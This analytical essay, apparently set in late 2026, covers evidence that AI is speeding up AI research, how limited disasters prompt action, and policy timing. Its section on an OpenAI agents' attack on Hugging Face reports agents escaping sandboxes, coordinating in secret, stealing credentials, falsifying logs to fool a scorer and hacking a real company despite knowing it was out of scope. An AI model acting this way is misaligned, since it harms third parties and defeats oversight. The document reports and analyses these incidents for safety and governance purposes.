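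An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep increasing, and the factor doesn't show whether it is. If the pace jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, Anthropic would have made 1.9 years of ordinary progress in the following year, the same amount as if the pace had climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8. At a constant pace of 1.9, the next year would bring another 1.9 years of progress. If the pace instead kept climbing at the same rate, the next year would bring 3.7 years of progress and end with a pace of 4.6. METR's estimate for October 2026 is too wide to distinguish between these two cases.

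The factor also does not measure how much more productive the staff are. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

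Ho and Whitfill's formula for research with limited computing power shows how large that difference could be. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds and stays fixed, twelve times as much labour multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. A twelvefold gain for individuals could therefore fit with a company moving about twice as fast. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress would take about five times as much labour, so it is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. The weight is a rough guess, so this calculation doesn't make the polls reliable.

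The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier growth rate. If an index score rose by 8 points a year in the earlier period and by 15 in the later one, the ratio is 1.9. If the early scores were unreliable and the true earlier rise was 10 points a year, the ratio is 1.5. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the index's emphasis on tasks that are easy to check. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen recently and the index has sometimes understated how much AI's practical effects were growing.

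Even a constant twofold speedup would give outsiders less warning, because any delay before a model's release would hide twice as much progress. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks at a single company. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader work, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

### Anthropic's threshold and its earlier evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Broadly, the company reaches it when AI doubles the pace of progress. If all the speed-up counts, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic right at the threshold. If only the part due to AI counts, the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 puts it slightly below. The uncertainty in either figure is much larger than its distance from the threshold. Ajeya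 Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anyone relying on that version had to wait until November for the correction. An early warning threshold is much less useful to the public if people learn only months later that a company may have crossed it.

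METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and there were problems with the wording of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

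METR's deeper criticism was that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it automated all of it. METR then found something close to this in the autumn, when AI was still working mostly as an assistant. METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys and asked for more leading indicators.

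Anthropic's evidence was much better by November, with index scores for unreleased models and data on computing power as well as surveys. The public could still check little of it. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February case had also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic didn't publish.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day METR published its assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could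 give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

This is a good reason to withhold the details of a new training method, but a weaker one for withholding the broader figures that Chan and colleagues recommend, such as the split of research spending between people and chips, because those figures reveal much less about how to copy the result. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, so it had reasons to appear fast and to keep its methods from competitors. McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress and say where it stood against its policy.

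On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, carry out assessments inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people there for four months. OpenAI may ask the organisations to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The initial assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so they may reveal little about acceleration.

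### How forecasters read the result

The AI Futures Project responded within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which they reckoned was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

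Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. Their methods produce somewhat different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

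| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

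The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic's own staff. One mistake could therefore shift several of the dates together. The February date is also weak because it comes from a model that had given the observed speed-up a very low probability, and the few simulations that match the speed-up may do so for the wrong reason. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

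Straight-line extrapolation of recent progress reaches 2027 without any further acceleration, which makes it the more persuasive part of their case. It still assumes that research taste will keep improving at the recent rate, and research taste is harder to measure than coding.

Christiano gave a similar view in three public lectures in November. He expected AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI began to automate AI research. This could soon lead to billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best human experts at almost everything. He thought systems far more capable than today's might exist within six to twelve months.

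Christiano has long been the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. His forecast can be consistent with that view, since his definition of a slow takeoff allows growth to speed up very sharply. But people would have much less time to learn from weaker systems under his forecast than the word "gradual" suggests. He spoke only for himself, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, so he may know things that outsiders don't. Outsiders can't check how much of his confidence comes from inside knowledge.

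The writer Ramez Naam draws almost the opposite conclusion from data on everyday work at AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its AI systems succeeded at research tasks of different lengths, and extended the series in November. Google released a similar chart for a single period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) puts the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

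Estimates that convert index scores into METR time horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the difference arises because METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a threefold or fourfold gap.

A large gap wouldn't delay things much if both measures grew at the same rate. A thirty-three-fold gap is about five doublings, or twenty months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure at 80 percent success grew much more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend.

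Part of the explanation could be that researchers give the models harder and vaguer tasks as they improve, which keeps the success rate down. A success rate of 80 percent is also a demanding standard for an assistant. If a researcher can check an answer in five minutes, it may be worth delegating a four-hour task even if the model succeeds only half the time. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence that AI systems don't yet do long research projects reliably on their own, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, which is about research that people do with AI's help, at a company whose data Naam hardly uses.

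Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. METR rules out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting what others have discovered, but this growth ends once it catches up.

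### What the public evidence can decide

The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that AI research already runs itself. METR, McCandlish and OpenAI's workplace data all indicate that people still do essential parts of it. It is also hard to argue that nothing has changed at Anthropic, since even METR's lowest alternative estimate of the speedup is above 1. But 1.1 would be a very small speedup, and the case for a larger one depends on scores that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

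The public evidence can't yet show whether an acceleration is due mainly to money and catching up or mainly to AI. METR's 80 percent is a guess based partly on redacted material. Annual figures for Anthropic's research staff, experimental computing and data spending would help show how much faster its research should have become without better AI. If those inputs grew no faster than before, Imas and Garicano's explanation would be much weaker.

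Repeated measurements are needed to tell whether AI has given research a single boost or a growing one. The AI Futures Project uses a speed-up factor of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November 2026. If the factor keeps growing at that rate, it will be about 2.4 in May 2027. If the boost was a single one, the factor will stay near 1.7. METR said it would not be surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it would have to narrow that range a lot to distinguish between these two cases.

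OpenAI's workplace data offer a clearer test, because a system that can replace every human researcher must reliably complete tasks that take days. If the 80 percent figure is still below an hour in the spring of 2027, even though researchers are giving AI similar tasks, the AI Futures Project's dates will look much too early. If it has reached a full working day, Naam's main objection will have failed. The project's earliest straight-line estimate puts the superhuman AI researcher only a few months after that reading.

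## Do limited disasters lead to action in time?

Anthropic could redact much of the evidence behind METR's estimate, but a company can't easily hide an accident that harms somebody else. A **warning shot** is a visible, limited harm or near miss that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act. It provides evidence of danger but, unlike a fire alarm, doesn't necessarily make everyone ready to act together. An explosion that injures two workers may convince every engineer in an industry that a process is unsafe, but each factory may still wait for the others to change first.

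A limited disaster leads to action in time only under four conditions:

- The harm is small enough for people to recover from it.
- People who could act find out about it.
- They explain it correctly, including what a worse version would look like.
- It happens early enough for them to put a remedy in place before the point of no return.

The 2022 Cold Takes essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* notes that discussions of how likely an AI takeover is often become discussions of how people would respond to warning signs.

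In Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, weaker systems misbehave first and do limited damage. The hopeful view is that engineers can then study each accident, and officials have a reason to act that doesn't depend on a forecast.

Those who doubt that limited disasters lead to action in time expect people to explain the accidents away. Every accident has some ordinary cause, such as a badly configured computer, and anyone who doesn't want to slow down can blame that. People may also fix the symptom and leave the cause. Christiano said in his November lectures that when developers penalise AI models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A developer who responded to an accident this way might see fewer accidents afterwards without being any safer.

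### Thalidomide and Covid

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women. It harmed more than 10,000 children, many of them born with missing or shortened limbs, and the German maker withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. But the American distributor had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and the agency later counted 17 affected births.

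Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for more than two years, and his bill was in trouble, when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a version of the bill 87 days later. It required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug could no longer go on sale because the agency had missed its deadline for objecting.

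All four conditions held in the United States. Few American children were affected, newspapers printed photographs of the injuries, doctors had traced them to a single drug, thalidomide, and most of the harm the law could prevent was still to come. In West Germany, where the drug had been on sale for four years, the disaster was not a limited one. The remedy didn't fit the problem exactly, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative and would have passed a test of effectiveness. Kefauver had drafted his bill mainly to address other abuses. Congress acted quickly because it already had a bill in front of it and an agency that could enforce it.

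Covid-19 shows that action can be slow even after a disaster. It killed millions of people, so the harm was not limited, but it could still have served as a warning about worse pandemics, including one that starts in a laboratory. Some researchers alter viruses in ways that can make them more contagious or more harmful. The US government issued tighter rules for such work in May 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began. A year later, as those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them and to pause funding for the most dangerous experiments.

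Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and people who reject the laboratory theory see less reason to restrict laboratories. Many virologists also argued that the pandemic made their experiments more necessary, because the results help people prepare for the next one. For these reasons, the pandemic led to a slower and less settled response on laboratory restrictions than the American thalidomide cases did on drugs, even though it was thousands of times larger.

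These two cases suggest that the size of the harm matters less than whether people agree on its cause and already have a remedy, but two cases are too few to show how often warnings work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest test for AI came in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

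The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate run, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI said none of its customers' data was affected.

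The harm was therefore limited, but partly by luck. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for information about their test. 80,000 Hours points out that nobody knows what a similar group of agents would have done to a hospital or a bank.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
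| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing, and the agents rebuild their message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a culprit |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the attack |
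| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

Sixty-eight days passed between the agents' first known message and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack. If research were moving at ten times its usual pace, a delay that long would cover nearly two years of ordinary progress. OpenAI also learned the full truth partly from the victim, Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that it had already done so.

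This attack was visible because its victim noticed it and went public. Other incidents were less visible. In May and June, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The public learned of this only in September, from independent researchers. After the July attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. One visible attack thus exposed several incidents that people had missed, which is a benefit of a warning shot.

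Later accidents may be harder to detect. Cotra (2026) was one of three outside investigators from METR and the safety group Redwood Research. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reports that about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but the same method could mislead a person. The examples Cotra saw were crude, but she couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones that the investigators had missed.

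### Two explanations of the attack

The first public explanation was wrong about the motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. The newsletter Platformer repeated this, then corrected it in late August after the investigators reported that the agents had already found a way to work out any answer before the attack began. In their messages, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check *how* they had found the answers, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

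Even with the facts corrected, people disagreed about what the attack showed. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, attributes it mainly to poor engineering. The agents could alter part of the log of their own actions, which violates a basic rule of auditing. OpenAI could also have monitored network traffic from the test machines, as is standard practice. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, from the security research firm IANS (2026), likewise emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance.

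Some of the evidence in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this reading. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. This 22 percent of the test accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the trouble came mostly from agents stuck on problems that may have had no solution. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. The company also found that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

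A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs so many agents. If one agent in ten would attack without these safeguards and one in a thousand with them, about 30 out of 30,000 agents would still attack. A single success could help all the others if they could communicate.

Poor containment also doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI found that during one training run, models increasingly probed the systems around them and sometimes received rewards for cheating this way. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often wrote that hacking a real company was outside their assignment, but most continued anyway. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. Some agents refused to take part.

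Christiano gives the gravest reading, arguing that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Agents escaped their restrictions, organised in secret, collected credentials, interfered with the records of their actions and ended up in control of the computers that ran their tests. In his view, the main escalations missing were treating people as obstacles to overcome and aiming at a complete takeover.

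Those are large omissions. The agents pursued a test score, which no government would ordinarily stop them from getting. They were also poorly organised. They interrupted one another's work, and most of them stopped at once on 12 July for reasons nobody has established. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano accepts that such incidents have caused only "very small-scale harms" but warns that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems could do irreversible damage.

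Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, and a full takeover would still require defeating people who know they are under attack. Still, Cotra investigated the incident and came to see it as more serious after seeing the records, so her judgment is better evidence than that of a commentator who found what he expected.

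Some commentators also dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt, a claim Zvi Mowshowitz rebutted in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses another argument for dismissing it, that AI systems have cheated on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers, so the combination was nothing new. This is a fair account of the cause, but being predictable doesn't make the danger any smaller.

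The condition of a correct explanation was therefore only partly met. By the end of August the public had a good account of the attack on Hugging Face, but no independent account of how agents then broke into OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The causes are also disputed, which affects what response is needed. If Haldar is right about them, better containment is enough, but the researchers cited in Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents despite better security as agents become more capable.

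### The response from July to November

OpenAI immediately tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted that this would slow its research. On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter. According to 80,000 Hours, they called on the US government to create ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, and the letter didn't commit any of their employers to doing so.

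As with Covid, people used the same event to argue for both tighter control and more openness. Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. According to Platformer, frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance for sharing open security tools. Wider access to such tools could help the next victim defend itself, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from losing control of its own agents.

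In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August, two days after its report on the incident. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 3 September, Agence France-Presse reported that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, the model it had delayed.

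Congress sent questions, a senator opened an investigation, and two legislators announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Then on 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

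A further incident led to OpenAI's broadest pause. On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

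Governments acted in the same week. Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed at about the same time never to "stifle" AI.

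The autumn brought more warnings than commitments. In October, AI systems produced new results in mathematics that Christiano thought exceeded the previous decade's progress. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he calls this an extremely alarming warning shot for many people, because machine learning resembles mathematics and could see a similar surge. It harmed nobody, so it was a demonstration of ability rather than a disaster. By November some outside evaluators had access to the companies, but Mother Jones noted that it still depended on company policy.

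### Whether the response slowed development

The response slowed some of OpenAI's work. Its largest training run started later than planned, and the September pause covered both the training and use of its best models, which could directly delay research. Nobody has published a figure for the time lost. Even if a company's progress had stopped during the two-week pause in August, it would have lost about 4 percent of a year's work. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's speed-up estimates imply that the pace of progress rose by about 42 percent between May and November.

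A shelved release is poor evidence that AI development has slowed. Shelving a model protects the public if it may exceed its instructions, but the company can still use it for its own research if its other rules allow this. If that research continues, shelving the release also leaves outsiders further behind.

There is little sign of an industry-wide slowdown. METR estimates that Anthropic was moving at double its earlier pace in October, after its summer pauses. OpenAI reported in November that its models' rate of progress had increased only slightly. The pauses may have held that figure down, so it is weak evidence of how fast the company would have moved without them. Christiano said in November that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming within four years.

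Whether the warning came early enough depends on how much time is left. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He doubted that companies' risk assessment and governance were mature enough for them to notice when things started to go wrong. He wanted the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, if a company slowed down during an intelligence explosion, a rival might steal its system and carry on.

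If he is right about the dates, the July attack left time for companies to stop and for governments to use powers they already had, but not for a law that takes several years to pass and enforce. If Narayanan is right that AI will transform the world over decades, there is plenty of time to turn the lessons of the attack into binding rules. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, a shorter gap than the one between the *Post*'s story and the drug law in 1962. But the accord gave no official the power to stop a training run, whereas the drug law let an agency keep a dangerous product off the market.

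## Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Congress passed its drug law less than three months after the *Post*'s story in 1962 because Senator Kefauver already had a bill. Anyone who wants a law ready for an intelligence explosion also has to write it while experts still disagree about whether one is coming.

David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the **Collingridge dilemma**, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, people and institutions have by then adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct the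 controls.

In Collingridge's account, a technology can still be controlled late, but this might not be possible in a fast takeoff, because the harm could become apparent only after the point of no return.

Collingridge wanted decisions about technology to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them if they prove wrong. Genus and Stirling list his other strategies, including keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. On this view, many small units leave more room to change course than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly by that standard, since a handful of companies develop it in enormous data centres. This concentration has one advantage for regulators, because they have few sites to inspect.

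### The costs of acting early and late

Here, acting early means acting before there is strong evidence of a takeoff, and acting late means waiting for that evidence.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act early** | Some benefits of AI arrive later, but governments have a chance to prevent a catastrophe | Some benefits arrive later, and officials have to rewrite rules that fit the new systems badly | The costs bring little in return, and the people who raised the alarm lose credibility |
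| **Act late** | The measures may come after the point of no return | Some avoidable accidents happen first, but officials can learn from them | Almost no cost |

Whether to act early depends on how likely a fast takeoff is and how large the losses from early action and from a catastrophe would be. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 10 percent, and acting early would lower the chance of catastrophe in a fast takeoff by 5 percentage points. Early action then prevents a catastrophe in 0.5 percent of cases, so it is worthwhile if the losses it causes are less than 1/200 of those from the catastrophe.

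If the catastrophe is human extinction, almost any measure passes this test, but it is harder to tell whether the measure lowers the risk at all. The 5-point reduction falls to zero if acting late would have worked just as well, and the measure raises the risk if it holds back the most careful company and lets a reckless one take the lead.

The cost of a mistaken rule also depends on how easily it can be reversed. A rule that costs $1 billion a year will cost $2 billion in total if it expires after two years, but $30 billion if nobody can repeal it for thirty. A company can restart a paused training run within days, and a legislature can repeal a reporting requirement fairly easily. It is much harder to abolish an agency that has acquired staff and allies, or to revive a data centre that investors have abandoned.

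A government that delays action can safely act later only if useful evidence arrives before the point of no return. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this problem the evidence dilemma, since anyone who waits for certainty about an explosion will have no time left to prepare. They add that much of the preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary. That is true of emergency plans and staff training, but limits on AI development could be expensive.

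Acting early also means responding to some false alarms. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 5 percent chance of starting in any given year, and an alarm detects 90 percent of explosions but also goes off in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would be real. If every alarm shut down the industry for a year, people would probably disconnect it after the first false alarm. They might tolerate the same error rate if the alarm led only to an inspection and a shutdown required further evidence.

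### How much time an alarm gives

Suppose a regulator judges that AI systems will become dangerous at a certain level of ability and sets an alarm at an eighth of that level. Ability then has to double three times between the alarm and the danger. The first doubling takes four months, and the warning time depends on how long the others take:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | The three doublings, in months | Warning time | Time left if people hear the alarm four months late |
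|---|---|---|---|
| The same length | 4 + 4 + 4 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 13 percent shorter | 4 + 3.5 + 3 | 10.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half as long | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 months | 3 months |

In the growth equation, the difference between the exponents λ and β is 0.2 for the second row and 1 for the third. Chan and colleagues' average estimates for a fully automated company fall between these values. With their estimates, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, which would give a little over nine months.

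Acceleration therefore shortens the warning time less than one might expect, at least over three doublings. A delay in receiving the warning can matter more. Four months is a realistic delay. METR found that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but this finding did not become public until 5 November.

A regulator could also misjudge where the danger begins. If it is four doublings of ability away rather than three, people gain another four months at a constant pace, but only two weeks if each doubling takes half as long as the last. A safety margin that looks large when measured in ability may add very little time.

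Legislation takes much longer than any of these warnings would allow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. In those sixty-four months, ability that doubled every four months would double sixteen times. If that pace held, an alarm that gave this much warning would have to go off when ability was about 1/65,000 of the dangerous level, and nobody could then say with confidence what the alarm meant.

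The comparison is a little unfair, because the Act covers much more than frontier AI, and legislators can move faster in an emergency. The Act's history also gives some support to starting early. The original proposal came out nineteen months before ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but legislators could add them because they already had a draft to amend. Once a law is in place, an official can respond to an alarm by using an existing power, which could take only days.

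### Three priorities for governments

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues sets out what such a law might contain. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in, and they give three priorities:

- Find out how far AI companies have automated their research.
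- Develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion.
- Prepare society to adapt to its effects.

The first priority addresses a gap in current reporting rules, which either don't adequately cover a company's own use of AI for research or don't specify what it must report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report standard figures on how they divide research spending between people and computing power, how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms are improving. Companies would also report incidents with internal systems and explain how they decide to use those systems more widely.

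Governments could also require independent evaluators to test a system before the company uses it internally. This rule would close the loophole through which OpenBrain avoids outside testing in the *AI 2027* scenario. A stronger measure is to place auditors permanently inside the companies. Chan and colleagues point to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants and to the federal supervision of banks. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted some outside evaluators in 2026, but they did so voluntarily and kept a say over what the evaluators could publish. A law could give auditors the right to see the evidence and report it to the government, even if the public version is redacted.

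Reporting and auditing are good candidates for early action, though they don't slow an intelligence explosion by themselves. They impose fairly little burden, are easy to reverse, and help in deciding whether to do anything more burdensome.

Under the second priority, a government might let a company continue only if it monitors its automated research properly, or it might limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. If the limit were one doubling every four months, the alarm in the example would give twelve months' warning even if the company could go faster. The limit works only if regulators can measure capabilities, and a company could evade it by improving its models in ways the tests don't cover.

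Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. Such a pause could let hospitals and businesses keep using the models they already have. They suggest running some automated research on isolated networks, so that a system that escapes its controls can't reach the outside world.

Any limit on the pace of AI development also delays its benefits. If better AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 100,000 more deaths. Chan and colleagues accept that governments must weigh such losses against the risks, and they propose tax incentives, prizes and computing power for work such as finding treatments for neglected diseases. These measures could reduce the losses but not eliminate them, because nobody knows beforehand which general improvement in AI a treatment will depend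 on.

A government could also abuse the power to slow research by using a badly designed law to hold back every company except its favourite. Even a limit imposed in good faith tends to keep the leading companies ahead, because it stops rivals from catching up quickly. Lawmakers in California and New York tried to spare small companies by applying the main duties in their AI laws only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups say they still bear a burden despite such exemptions. Expiry dates and court review would make abuse easier to correct, but both could weaken a measure when it is needed.

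Much of the third priority would be useful in every column of the decision table. It includes emergency plans, defences against AI-assisted attacks, and ways for citizens to detect unlawful uses of AI by their own government. Narayanan expects no explosion, but his case for resilience leads to some of the same policies. In biology, such defences need a long head start. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

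### Preparing before an explosion starts

Some people who expect superintelligence think work on anything except its safety can wait. They reason that if the system shares its developers' aims, it will solve the remaining problems, and if it doesn't, people will have lost control anyway.

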